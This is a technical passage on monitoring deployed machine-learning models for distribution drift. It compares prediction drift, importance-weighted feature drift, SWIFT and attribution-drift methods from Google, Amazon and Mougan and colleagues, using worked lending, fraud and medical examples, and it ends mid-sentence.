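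### Why drift shrinks from inputs to predictions

A model computes its predictions from its inputs, and Shapley attributions fall in between. Software computes the attributions from the inputs, and because of the efficiency property they determine the prediction. Each stage is therefore a function of the one before, and the *data-processing inequality* applies. For a suitable measure of divergence $D$,

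$$D(\text{inputs}) \ge D(\text{attributions}) \ge D(\text{predictions}),$$

where each term compares the reference and live distributions at that stage.

When drift is measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a model's predictions can't drift more than its inputs. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) notes that this divergence equals a mutual information. If a coin flip decides whether to draw a case from the reference data or the live data, the divergence is the amount of information the case carries about the flip. The prediction can't carry more information about the flip than the inputs do, because it is computed from them.

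PSI also satisfies the inequality. The Wasserstein distance does not, because a model that multiplies its input by ten also multiplies the distance by ten. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does not either, because it depends on the order of the values, which a model can change.

In a numerical example, every applicant has either a car loan or a personal loan, and the model adds 0.1 to the risk for either. It ignores whether the application came through the website or a branch, which is unrelated to the type of loan. Both features are split 50/50 in the reference data and 60/40 in the live data.

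| Stage | What changes | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Loan type and application channel | 0.08 |
| Attributions | Loan type only | 0.04 |
| Predictions | Nothing, as every applicant gets the same score | 0 |

The inequality requires the software to compute attributions the same way for both datasets, filling in missing features from the same reference cases. It also concerns the joint distribution of all the inputs, whereas most monitors score one feature at a time. Suppose a model flags applicants who have two particular risk factors. Each factor is present in 50% of applicants in both datasets, but the two are independent in the reference data and always occur together in the live data. Each feature's PSI is zero, although the share of flagged applicants doubles from 25% to 50% and the PSI of the predictions is 0.27.

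Rabanser and colleagues found that monitoring a classifier's outputs detected shift better than monitoring its inputs. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which describes the true distributions, because a monitor has only samples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a team that tests each one must divide its 5% false-alarm rate among 784 tests. With 10,000 reference images and 50 live ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for a single pixel would have to exceed about 0.32, compared with about 0.25 for one of ten class probabilities. The classifier has also learned to combine many small differences between images into a few numbers, so a shift that is faint in every pixel may be clear in its outputs.

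Even so, small windows limit what a monitor can detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that choose between options, which uses a chi-squared test to compare the mix of choices in the latest 50 decisions with the reference mix. In a single test at the 5% level, an even split between two options has to shift to about 64/36 before it counts as a change. *SHIFT-JEV* limits false alarms to 5% of whole streams without a shift, rather than 5% of tests, so the change has to be even larger.

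### A false alarm and a missed failure

Prediction drift can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. As an example of a false alarm, suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of patients with a disease and 90% of those without it. If the disease rises from 5% to 10% of patients, the share the model flags rises from $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$ to 18%. With 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 live ones, a standard significance test would raise an alarm. But the model still errs on 10% of patients, so the shift is benign.

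The team could miss the shift, depending on the score it uses. The PSI of the flagged share is only 0.01, far below any common alarm level. The shift may deserve attention even though the error rate is unchanged. Before the rise, 32% of flagged patients had the disease, and afterwards 50% do, so a risk estimate printed next to the flag would now be too low. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early cancer, cites work that found that a change in how common a disease is matters most for recalibrating the model, setting the decision rule and assessing performance.

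In the second, worse example, a model gives half of all applicants a risk score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The scores are accurate, so 20% of the first group default and 80% of the second. Then a software update reverses the coding of the yes/no field that the model uses, and the groups swap scores. Half of all applicants still score 0.2 and half still score 0.8, so the average score, the histogram and the share above any threshold are unchanged. Every measure of prediction drift is therefore exactly zero, although the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 has risen from 20% to 80%.

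Attributions would not reveal this fault either, because they also just swap places. A joint test on all the inputs might reveal it if the reversed field used to be related to another field, such as income.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct shifts that leave the outputs unchanged, but they think such shifts may be very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately. Exact cancellation is probably rare, because it needs two equal groups, but a monitor can also miss a failure when the cancellation is only partial. If 60% of applicants scored 0.2 and 40% scored 0.8 before the exchange, the PSI would be 0.16, below the 0.25 alarm level in the credit-scoring setup described above. Fraudsters also have a reason to look like ordinary customers, so the assumption that shifts are not deliberate is weakest in fraud detection.

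Combining signals can help with the first kind of error. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that different shifts need different detectors. Its method distinguishes changes in how common a disease is, changes in the images, and mixtures of the two. A hospital can recalibrate its model if only the disease rate has changed, but staff might check a scanner if the images have changed.

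### A streaming monitor for fraud models

Pinto and colleagues built SAMM, a monitor of prediction drift, at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. It works on a stream of payments, where reliable fraud labels can take weeks to arrive. SAMM uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the histogram of model scores for roughly the last half day of transactions with the histogram for the three days before. It raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the 95th percentile of its past values.

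The alarm does not distinguish a popular sale, which may cause more false fraud alerts, from a real attack. SAMM therefore trains a domain classifier to separate recent transactions from earlier ones, and reports the most distinctive features and transactions. It also plots how quickly the divergence falls as it removes the top-ranked transactions. If removing them has no more effect than removing random ones, the alarm is probably false.

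Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on more than 22 million stored transactions from five fraud models. They sent data scientists 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from moments when the scores had barely changed, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The data scientists were more confident that the alarm reports were genuine, and the gap widened after they saw the plot. But they did not find a clearer pattern in those reports. For one of the two clients, the difference in confidence before they saw the plot was not statistically significant. Pinto and colleagues suspected they had set that client's threshold too low. One of its models had also been replaced during the test, which moved the scores abruptly for a reason unrelated to customers.

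The study measured whether experts believed the alarms, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accuracy. Because the threshold is set at the 95th percentile, about 5% of values exceed it even when nothing unusual is happening. The reference window moves forward with the data, so a change that takes months may never produce a large difference between neighbouring windows. Pinto and colleagues intended SAMM for sudden changes over hours or days, and Feedzai planned to add it to its product.

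### Explaining a change in the average prediction

SAMM's report ranks transactions and features but does not show how much each change in the data moved the scores. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from J.P. Morgan's research group, presents a method for calculating this for the average prediction. The method applies the Shapley formula to changes in the make-up of the data instead of to the features of a single case.

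The simplest case is a decision tree, whose average prediction depends only on the proportion of cases that go each way at every split. A hypothetical tree splits applicants first by whether they have a job and then, for those who do, by whether they earn over \$50,000. The predicted chance of approval is 0.9 for high earners, 0.5 for other workers and 0.1 for people without a job. In the reference data, 80% of applicants have a job and 50% of those are high earners, so the average prediction is 0.58. In the live data, the proportions are 90% and 75%, and the average is 0.73.

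The method divides this rise of 0.15 between employment and earnings by changing one proportion at a time. Changing employment first adds 0.06, and changing it second adds 0.07, so its share is the average, 0.065. The change in earnings gets the remaining 0.085. So more of the rise came from higher earnings among workers than from more applicants having jobs.

A random forest averages many trees, so no single tree determines its prediction. The method analyses each tree separately, adds a term for the part of the shift that the tree's splits can't explain, and keeps the tree for which this term is smallest. For a neural network, it first grows a tree to analyse. Bewley and colleagues applied the forest version to a model that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, whose average prediction fell by 0.253 between two periods. The best tree left only 0.4% of the fall unexplained, and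 attributed most of the fall to an increase in tumours with low values on one measure of their cells' nucleoli. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged under 6% for every type of model, although it was occasionally much larger.

The method can explain a change in the average of any number computed for each case, including the share of cases above a threshold, which is an average of ones and zeros. It cannot explain a change that leaves the average the same. For example, if two groups of equal size swap scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the average stays at 0.5.

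## Feature drift weighted by importance in the reference data

Prediction drift can miss feature changes whose effects on the predictions cancel out, and it doesn't identify which feature is responsible. Importance-weighted drift avoids both problems by keeping a separate drift score for every feature.

### The weighted score

Let $s_i$ be the drift score of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its importance, which the team measures once on the reference data and rescales so that the weights of all $n$ features add up to 1. The weighted score is

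$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i.$$

Suppose a lender's model uses income, length of credit history and application channel, and the team measures drift by PSI. In one month the first two hardly change, but the lender closes most of its branches, and the split between website and branch applications goes from 50/50 to about 89/11.

| Feature | Weight | PSI | Weight × PSI | PSI needed to reach 0.2 alone |
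|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| Credit history | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.57 |
| Application channel | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 4.00 |

The weighted score is 0.105 and the plain mean of the three PSI values is 0.32, so only the plain mean exceeds the alarm line of 0.2. The weighted score probably gives the better result, because the model hardly relies on the channel.

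The averaging can also hide a serious shift. If only income drifts, with a PSI of 0.30, that is a large change by the usual rule of thumb, but $S$ is only $0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.18$, and the plain mean is even lower, at 0.10. This dilution gets worse as the number of features grows. If the most important of 300 features has a weight of 0.1, it needs a PSI of 2 to reach the 0.2 threshold by itself, which is roughly the PSI when an even split becomes 98/2.

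A team can lower the threshold, but the rule of thumb is for single features and can't be used to decide how far to lower it. The team could draw many random batches from the reference data, compute $S$ for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This limits only the alarms due to chance.

$S$ also adds up the sizes of the shifts and ignores their directions. If a model's output depends on income minus debt, and both rise by the same amount, the drift scores for both features go up while the predictions stay the same.

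### Importance and drift in monitoring products

Vendors adopted the idea mainly to reduce alerts. *All Data Drift is Not Created Equal* (2020), a blog post from DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running models, argues that teams who get too many meaningless alerts soon ignore them all. It recommends checking whether a drifting feature is important before paying data scientists to rebuild the model.

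According to DataRobot's *Data drift*, the platform plots each feature's PSI against its importance instead of adding up the scores. Two thresholds, one for drift (0.15 by default) and one for importance, determine each feature's color. Features above both are red, drifting features of low importance are yellow, and the rest are green. According to DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, one red feature marks the whole deployment as "Failing" by default, while yellow features only mark it as "At Risk".

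This rule prevents dilution. It would mark the model as "Failing" because of the lender's income drift of 0.30, which the weighted score missed. It would mark the model as "At Risk" because of the branch closures, provided the channel counts as a feature of low importance. However, the thresholds are abrupt. A feature just below the importance threshold can drift by any amount and the deployment will still only be "At Risk".

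How the chart measures importance depends on the type of model. For models that customers build on the platform or upload as custom models, DataRobot uses permutation importance. For models that run elsewhere, it uses the ACE (alternating conditional expectations) score, which measures how well each feature by itself predicts the outcome. That score doesn't depend on which model the customer deployed, so for these models the chart doesn't really show how much the model relies on each feature.

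Customers can override the importance scores by excluding features they expect to drift, or by starring a feature so that it counts as important regardless of its score. By default DataRobot picks the 25 features to track, but customers can choose their own. For most models built on the platform, they can also choose features that the model doesn't use. Such a feature may have no importance score, in which case the chart shows its importance as N/A.

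Fiddler, another monitoring company, does multiply the two numbers. Its *Data Drift* defines "prediction drift impact" as a feature's drift multiplied by its average effect on the predictions over the reference data. Fiddler calls this a heuristic to help users find the features behind a change in the predictions. But multiplying can rank features badly. In the lender's table the products are 0.030, 0.035 and 0.040, so the application channel comes first, although the model relies on it least. PSI has no upper limit, so a large enough drift can outweigh almost any difference in importance.

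The simplest approach is to monitor only the most important features. Superwise's product page *Drift monitoring* gives the example of a user who wants to monitor the five most important features in every fraud model. This amounts to giving those five features equal weights and all the others a weight of zero.

Monitoring only the highest-ranked features is risky when features are correlated, because correlated features share importance among themselves. Suppose five unrelated features have weights of 12% each, and ten closely related measures of repayment history have 4% each. Together, the repayment measures account for 40% of the total weight, more than three times as much as any other feature, but monitoring only the top five features would leave out all ten. Grouping related features before ranking them would solve this.

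A tool can also take the importance from the wrong model. Evidently's *Feature importance in data drift* covers an older version of an open-source monitoring library, which could list each feature's importance next to its drift score. By default, the library calculated importance by training a new random forest on the data, so the results describe that forest and not the deployed model.

### A year of network traffic

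Few studies have measured whether weighting helps. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted and unweighted scores on a year of traffic from an internet provider's backbone. Because the contents were encrypted, the classifier used the sizes, directions and timing of packets to identify which of more than a hundred services, such as websites and apps, each connection belonged to.

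For each new window of data, Soukup and colleagues computed a Wasserstein distance for every feature, normalised it, and combined the distances, weighted by the classifier's own feature importances. They trained two copies of the classifier on the first week and left one unchanged. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, they replaced the oldest reference data with the new window and retrained the other copy. They repeated the procedure without weights.

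The F1 score in the table combines the share of a service's connections that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that service that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| | Alarms | Mean drift score | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining, unweighted | 335 | 0.086 | 0.546 |
| No retraining, weighted | 191 | 0.053 | 0.546 |
| Retraining, unweighted | 28 | 0.026 | 0.856 |
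| Retraining, weighted | 33 | 0.029 | 0.857 |

Without retraining, weighting cut the alarms by 43%. That is an improvement only if the 144 missing alarms were false, and the study does not count false alarms. Many of the missing alarms were probably justified. In March a change in the network's monitoring equipment affected most of the services, and the classifier that was never retrained stayed inaccurate for the rest of the year, so an alarm on any day after the change would have been correct.

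Another problem is that weighting changes the scale of the scores. It lowered the average drift score from 0.086 to 0.053, but Soukup and colleagues kept the same default thresholds for both versions because they wanted a benchmark with fixed settings. Lowering a score reduces the number of alarms at a fixed threshold, whether or not the score becomes more informative. A fairer test would adjust each version's threshold until both raised the same number of alarms, then compare how many of those alarms fell on days when F1 had dropped.

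The results with retraining are more relevant to practice and show almost no difference. The weighted monitor raised five more alarms, and mean F1 was 0.002 higher, which the extra retraining alone could explain. Soukup and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is not significant, but argue that the weighted score follows F1 more closely because the classifier depends heavily on the first packets of a connection, and these packets change when services replace their security certificates. That is plausible, but they don't report a correlation between the weighted score and F1.

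Their other results suggest that the number of alarms is a poor measure of how well a monitor works. When they removed the 28 services that drifted most often and retrained as before, mean F1 rose to 0.91, although the monitor raised 53 alarms instead of 33. With all the services included, F1 sometimes fell for weeks between alarms, as it did from May to July, while the drift score barely moved. At weekends, by contrast, the score of the unchanged classifier sometimes almost reached the alarm threshold, although its performance changed little.

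Anyone using the method should check which formula their software follows. *MFWDD*, an earlier paper by Jančička, Soukup and colleagues, divides the weighted sum by the number of features, although the weights already add up to 1. The 2025 paper leaves out this division. Dividing would lower the lender's score from 0.105 to 0.035, and the score would shrink further whenever the team added a feature.

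### Importance measured on a live stream

When outcomes arrive quickly, a team doesn't need to set the feature importances in advance. Outbrain, which recommends articles and advertisements on other companies' websites, often learns soon after showing an item whether the user clicked on it. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitor Outbrain built for its prediction models, which can have hundreds of features.

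Drifter tracks several statistics for each feature, including its coverage (the share of cases that have a value for it), its cardinality (the number of distinct values) and its mutual information with the outcome, which measures how much the feature reveals about, say, whether a user will click. It compares each statistic with its value at an earlier time and raises an alert if the difference is too large or the statistic has become unusually variable. It does not combine the statistics into one score.

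Škrlj and colleagues describe a relevant production feature that went missing for a while, which lowered both its coverage and its mutual information with clicks. Both recovered, but the mutual information then varied more than before, which suggested that the process generating the feature had changed. A monitor with fixed weights would probably have detected the gap, but not the change in how informative the feature was about clicks.

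This is a single example, and Škrlj and colleagues give no figures for false or missed alarms. They do show that Drifter needs little compute, with each copy using two processor threads and under a gigabyte of memory in a system that makes up to a billion predictions per second. However, like the Lasso-based detector FIDD, Drifter measures a feature's relevance to the outcome, not to the model's output.

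### Two failures of fixed weights

A fixed weight is a single number for each feature, averaged over the reference data, so it can be wrong for cases outside that data and for particular ranges of values within it.

The first failure is a missed alarm. Suppose a lender sets credit limits with the rule

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x_1$ is a limit based on income and $x_2$ is the number of loans the applicant has applied for in the past year. Nobody in the reference data has applied for more than four. Shuffling $x_2$ among these applicants changes no prediction, and its interventional attributions are all zero, so its weight is 0 and the weight of $x_1$ is 1.

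Then the credit bureau starts counting enquiries from price-comparison websites as loan applications. Now 30% of live applicants have five or more enquiries, and the model gives them a limit of zero. Applicants' incomes have not changed, so $x_1$ has not drifted. The drift in $x_2$ is very large, but the monitor multiplies it by zero. The weighted score is therefore 0, even though the model is wrongly rejecting 30% of applicants.

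Several other monitors would detect this. An unweighted score for $x_2$ would be high, and so would the drift in the predictions, because a limit of zero never occurred in the reference data. Attributions recomputed on the live data would give $x_2$ a large share. But a monitor like DataRobot's would turn yellow at most, and only if it tracked $x_2$, which is unlikely if it tracks the 25 most important features.

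The second failure is a false alarm. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the predicted risk of anyone who earns less than \$30,000 and treats all higher incomes alike. Income has a weight of 0.60. After an advertising campaign in wealthier areas, the incomes of live applicants look like this:

| Income | Reference data | Live data | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below \$30,000 | 20% | 20% | +0.2 |
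| \$30,000 to \$80,000 | 40% | 10% | none |
| Above \$80,000 | 40% | 70% | none |

Income has a PSI of 0.58 and a weight of 0.60, so it adds $0.60 \times 0.58 = 0.35$ to the weighted score, which is enough to exceed an alarm threshold of 0.2 on its own. But the shift in income has not affected any prediction, because it happened entirely within a range where the model's predictions don't vary with income. Income has a high weight because the model's predictions depend heavily on whether income is below or above \$30,000, and the monitor applies the same weight to shifts that don't cross that line.

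### SWIFT

One way to fix the second failure is to give each range of values its own weight. SWIFT (SHAP-Weighted Impact Feature Testing) does this for decision-tree models built with the LightGBM or XGBoost libraries. It is an open-source Python package whose latest release was in April 2026 (PyPI, 2026). It processes each feature in five steps.

1. It collects every threshold at which any tree in the model splits on the feature.
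2. It cuts the feature's range into buckets at those thresholds. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.0 give four buckets, and missing values get a fifth. No tree distinguishes between two values in the same bucket, so a feature can move within a bucket without changing any prediction.
3. It computes Shapley values for the reference cases and averages them within each bucket. It then replaces every value of the feature with the average for its bucket.
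4. It does the same to the live data, using the averages from the reference data, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of replaced values.
5. It pools the reference and live cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance again. By default it does this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

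In the income example, the trees split only at \$30,000. If income is independent of the other features, the average effect on risk is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The average Shapley value is therefore 0.16 for applicants below the threshold and −0.04 for those above it. The campaign moved nobody across the threshold, so SWIFT's score is zero.

If the share of applicants below \$30,000 had instead risen from 20% to 30%, a tenth of the cases would have moved by 0.20, for a score of 0.02, which equals the rise in average predicted risk. With the same two buckets, the PSI would be 0.05, which counts as stable, whereas the harmless shift had a PSI of 0.58.

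SWIFT also reduces the first failure. If the credit-limit model is a set of trees that split $x_2$ at 5, the bucket above 5 exists even though no reference case falls into it. This can happen when a lender trained the model on older and more varied data than its reference data. To fill an empty bucket, SWIFT takes real rows, ten by default, moves the feature's value into the bucket, and computes Shapley values for the altered rows. Live applicants in that bucket then get an average Shapley value very different from everyone else's, and the score rises. But the average depends on ten artificial applicants, who may combine values that never occur together.

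Combining the scores into one number can remove this safeguard. SWIFT's *Aggregation* page offers three ways to do this, which are taking the largest score, taking the mean score, or summing the scores weighted by each feature's mean absolute Shapley value in the reference data. The weighted sum brings back the fixed weight, which in this example would be zero or close to it.

SWIFT's significance test can miss drift in a single feature when a model has many features. SWIFT's *Threshold* page defines the p-value as one plus the number of random distances at least as large as the real one, divided by one plus the number of random splits. With 1,000 splits, the p-value cannot go below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. SWIFT then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With 300 features and a level of 5%, a feature can be flagged by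 itself only if its p-value is below about 0.00017, which is impossible with 1,000 splits.

At the default settings, a single drifting feature can therefore never trigger an alarm in a 300-feature model, however far it moves. At least six features would need very low p-values at once. This matters because monitors should catch faults in a single data feed, among other things. The problem disappears with about 6,000 random splits, or in models with 50 or fewer features.

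Averaging within buckets also hides effects that depend on two features together. Suppose a fraud model flags an order if exactly one of its billing and delivery addresses is abroad. In the reference data, half of the billing addresses and half of the delivery addresses are abroad, independently of each other. For orders with a foreign billing address, the billing address's Shapley value is 0.25 if the delivery address is domestic and −0.25 if it is abroad, so the bucket's average is zero. The averages for domestic billing addresses and for both delivery address buckets are also zero.

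If 90% of live billing addresses and 10% of live delivery addresses are abroad, and the two remain independent, the share of flagged orders rises from 50% to 82%, but SWIFT gives both features a score of zero. The simpler weighted score does much better here. Each feature has a PSI of 0.88 and a weight of 0.5, so $S$ is 0.88, far above any usual alarm threshold. Real models rarely consist only of such an interaction, but boosted trees are used partly because they capture interactions, and SWIFT will underestimate drift wherever interactions matter. The package overview in SWIFT's code repository includes no test results, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

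SWIFT can't detect drift in a feature that the trees never split on. The code on SWIFT's *Bucketing* page puts all of the feature's values, from minus infinity to infinity, into one bucket. Missing values have their own bucket, but the Shapley value of an unused feature is always zero, so both buckets have an average of zero. Each value in the reference and live data becomes 0, and the distance between them is 0. The random splits also give a distance of 0, so the p-value is exactly 1. If the lender's trees never split on age, SWIFT will report no drift in age even if every live applicant is suddenly 19 years old.

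## Drift in feature attributions

A monitor that fixes its weights in advance cannot react when a model starts to depend on a feature that hardly mattered in the reference data. Attribution drift measures avoid this problem by recomputing the attributions on the live data and comparing them with the reference attributions. Google compares the average size of the attributions, Amazon compares their ranking, and Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

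### What changes when a monitor recomputes attributions

The lender bases its credit limits on income. After the credit bureau changed how it counts loan applications, 30% of live applicants appeared to have five or more and wrongly got a limit of zero. The monitor with fixed weights still reported no drift.

Suppose the average limit in the reference data is \$10,000, and a live applicant with an average income now has six applications on file. The software fills in unknown features from the reference data, where everyone has fewer than five applications. The average predicted limit is \$10,000 when only the income is given, and zero when the number of applications is given, whatever the income. So the number of applications gets an attribution of −\$10,000 and income gets 0. If the affected applicants have the same mix of incomes as everyone else, the average absolute attribution of the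 number of applications rises from 0 to \$3,000 across all live applicants.

The software must fill in unknown features from the same reference cases for both datasets. In a linear model, the interventional attribution of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average in those cases. If everyone's income rises by \$5,000 and the software keeps the old average, every attribution to income changes by the coefficient times \$5,000. If it uses the live cases instead, the average also rises by \$5,000 and the attributions don't change. Mougan and colleagues make this mistake in one example. They shift both features of a linear model by an equal amount and measure the live attributions from the live averages, but conclude that the distribution of attributions has changed.

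### Google's difference in mean absolute attribution

The simplest comparison reuses the mean absolute attribution, the same number that serves as a fixed weight. For feature $i$ and a dataset of $m$ cases, with $\phi_i(x_j)$ the attribution of feature $i$ in case $j$,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\phi_i(x_j)|, \qquad \text{drift}_i = \bigl|A_i^{\text{live}} - A_i^{\text{ref}}\bigr|.$$

Google Cloud added this score to its monitoring service in September 2021. In *Monitoring feature attributions*, a post on the company's blog, Taly and Sato (2021) list the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as alternatives. They prefer the simple difference partly because it has the same units as the prediction, so a large value usually means a large effect on the model's output.

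Taly and Sato also point out practical advantages over scoring the features directly. Attributions are always numbers, so the same score works for income, postcode or a text encoded as hundreds of numbers. A team can also add up the attributions of related features and monitor the total. This would help with the ten measures of repayment history that each looked unimportant but together had 40% of the weight. A model with several classes has separate attributions for each class, and they recommend explaining the class that the model chose, or always the one that matters to the business, such as "fraud".

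Their main evidence is an incident at Google in October 2019. A monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, an engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users, that one feature had lost importance. The model's accuracy had dropped sharply at the same time. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features gained importance in place of the lost one, and the accuracy recovered. The feature came from another team, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases.

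If a model treats a missing value as an average one, the attribution for that case is close to zero. A feature that goes missing at random in half the cases therefore loses about half its mean absolute attribution, which explains why the score moved. A monitor that counted missing values would have detected the same fault without attributions. The attributions also showed that this feature mattered to the model, which is useful when hundreds of features have occasional gaps. Taly and Sato don't say how many other alerts the service raised or how many were false, so the incident shows that the method can work, but not how reliable it is.

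Google Cloud lists other common causes of a change in a feature's importance, only some of which are faults. They include new data sources, changes in how systems log data, seasonal changes in who uses the service, and updates to another model that supplies the feature.

One weakness is that the score discards the sign of the attributions. If a feature has an attribution of +0.3 in every reference case and −0.3 in every live case, its mean absolute attribution is 0.3 in both sets and the drift score is zero, although the feature now lowers each prediction by 0.3 instead of raising it. This extreme case can arise with methods such as Integrated Gradients, which measure attributions from a baseline case that the team picks.

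The problem remains when the software measures attributions from the reference average, even though positive and negative values then occur together from the start. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.8 for applicants who rent their home and 0.2 for those who own it, and the reference data contain equal numbers of each. The average prediction is 0.5, so renters have an attribution of +0.3 and owners −0.3. If 90% of live applicants rent, the average prediction rises to 0.74, but the mean absolute attribution is still 0.3, so the drift score is again zero. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of attributions would be 0.24, the same as the rise in the average prediction.

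Thresholds are also hard to set because attributions are in the units of the model's output. In the earlier example of a model that adds 0.2 to the risk of anyone who earns less than \$30,000, income has a mean absolute attribution of 0.064 in the reference data. If the share of applicants below that line grows from 20% to 30%, this rises by 0.012 to 0.076, while the average predicted risk rises by 0.02. Even if every live applicant earned less than \$30,000, the difference would be only 0.096. An alert threshold of 0.3, Google Cloud's default for feature distributions, would therefore never raise an alert about income in this model. A team has to choose a threshold for each model in the units of its output, or express the change as a share of the reference value.

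### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, a service for models that run on Amazon's cloud, compares how features rank by attribution. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted a score that responds to changes in the order of the features, and responds more strongly when a feature with a high attribution in the reference data drops down the order. They chose normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure best known for evaluating search results.

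The service sorts the features by attribution twice, once for the reference data and once for the live data. If $f_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the reference ranking, $f'_i$ the feature in position $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ the attribution of feature $f$ in the reference data, then

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)},$$

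where $m$ is now the number of features. The divisor is 1 for the top position, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third, so a feature counts for less the lower it ranks. The score is 1 when the two rankings agree. Model Monitor raises an alarm when it falls below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives a hypothetical example about college admissions. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the score on the SAT (a standardised test), 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order has reversed. The drift score's denominator is $0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040$. The numerator uses the same training attributions in the live order, $0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715$. The drift score is therefore $0.715/1.040 = 0.69$, and the service raises an alarm.

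Three features can rank in six ways, and the alarm depends on which of them occurs.

| Live ranking, most important first | NDCG | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank (unchanged) | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, GPA | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

If the two most important features swap places, the score is 0.93, which doesn't trigger an alarm. GPA falling from second place to last, below a feature that used to have a tenth of its attribution, doesn't trigger one either. In a model with only two features, a swap triggers the alarm only if the feature ranked second before the swap had less than about 62% of the other's attribution.

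This tolerance is useful because two features with nearly equal attributions may swap ranks by chance from one week to the next. The score hardly changes when they do, because it uses the sizes of their attributions in the reference data. Nigenda and colleagues justify the formula this way, but they don't explain the 0.90 threshold.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the live attributions only to rank the features. If the live attributions in the admissions example were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.04, the SAT score would have lost 70% of its attribution, but the ranking would be the same, so NDCG would be 1. Google's score for that feature would be 0.49.

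The same thing can happen with the credit-limit model. Suppose applicants' income-based limits differ from the \$10,000 average by a mean of \$4,000. For the applicants who wrongly get a limit of zero, income's attribution is half what it would otherwise be, so its mean absolute attribution in the live data is $0.7 \times 4{,}000 + 0.3 \times 2{,}000 = \$3{,}400$. The mean absolute attribution of the number of applications is \$3,000, so income still ranks first and NDCG is 1, although the model wrongly refuses 30% of applicants.

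### A classifier trained on attributions

Mougan and colleagues compare the whole distribution of attributions instead of an average or a ranking. They define *explanation shift* as a difference in the distribution of attributions between the reference data and the live data. They measure it with a classifier called the Explanation Shift Detector, which works in four steps.

1. The monitor computes attributions for held-out reference cases, which the deployed model did not train on. Attributions for the training cases could differ from live ones only because the model had memorised them.
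2. It computes attributions for the live cases.
3. It trains a domain classifier, usually a logistic regression, on the two sets of attributions.
4. It measures the classifier's AUROC on cases kept aside for the purpose. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and a higher value means that the attributions have shifted.

The classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions changed the most. Because the classifier uses signed attributions, it would detect the change from +0.3 to −0.3 that Google's score misses.

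The detector also raises alarms that a check for prediction drift would not, and some of them are false. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the model has learned exactly that sum. In the reference data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the live data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions keep the same distribution and accuracy. But the attributions of $x_1$, measured from the reference averages, move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, so even a very simple classifier can separate the two datasets perfectly. Taly and Sato acknowledge the same kind of false alarm, in which the attribution drifts of several features cancel out.

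Whether the alarm is false depends on the model, though. Mougan and colleagues say their synthetic tests use boosted decision trees, which don't extrapolate. A tree model trained on the reference data would treat any $x_1$ above 1 and any $x_2$ below 1 as about 1, so it would predict about 2 for every live case. Its mean squared error would rise by about 0.17, and its predictions would clearly drift. The reported finding that predictions did not change therefore fits a linear model better. The detector would raise an alarm for both models, although the shift harms only the trees.

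### Changes in the correlation between features

Taly and Sato of Google and Mougan and colleagues seem to disagree about whether attributions can reveal a change in the correlation between features when each feature's own distribution stays the same. Taly and Sato write that attribution drift can miss such a change if the model is linear. In one example, Mougan and colleagues conclude that a linear model's attributions do change.

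They are using different kinds of attribution. Suppose the model is $f(x) = a x_1 + b x_2$, both features are standard normal, and their correlation is $\rho$. The interventional attribution of $x_1$ is $a x_1$, whatever the correlation is. The conditional attribution is

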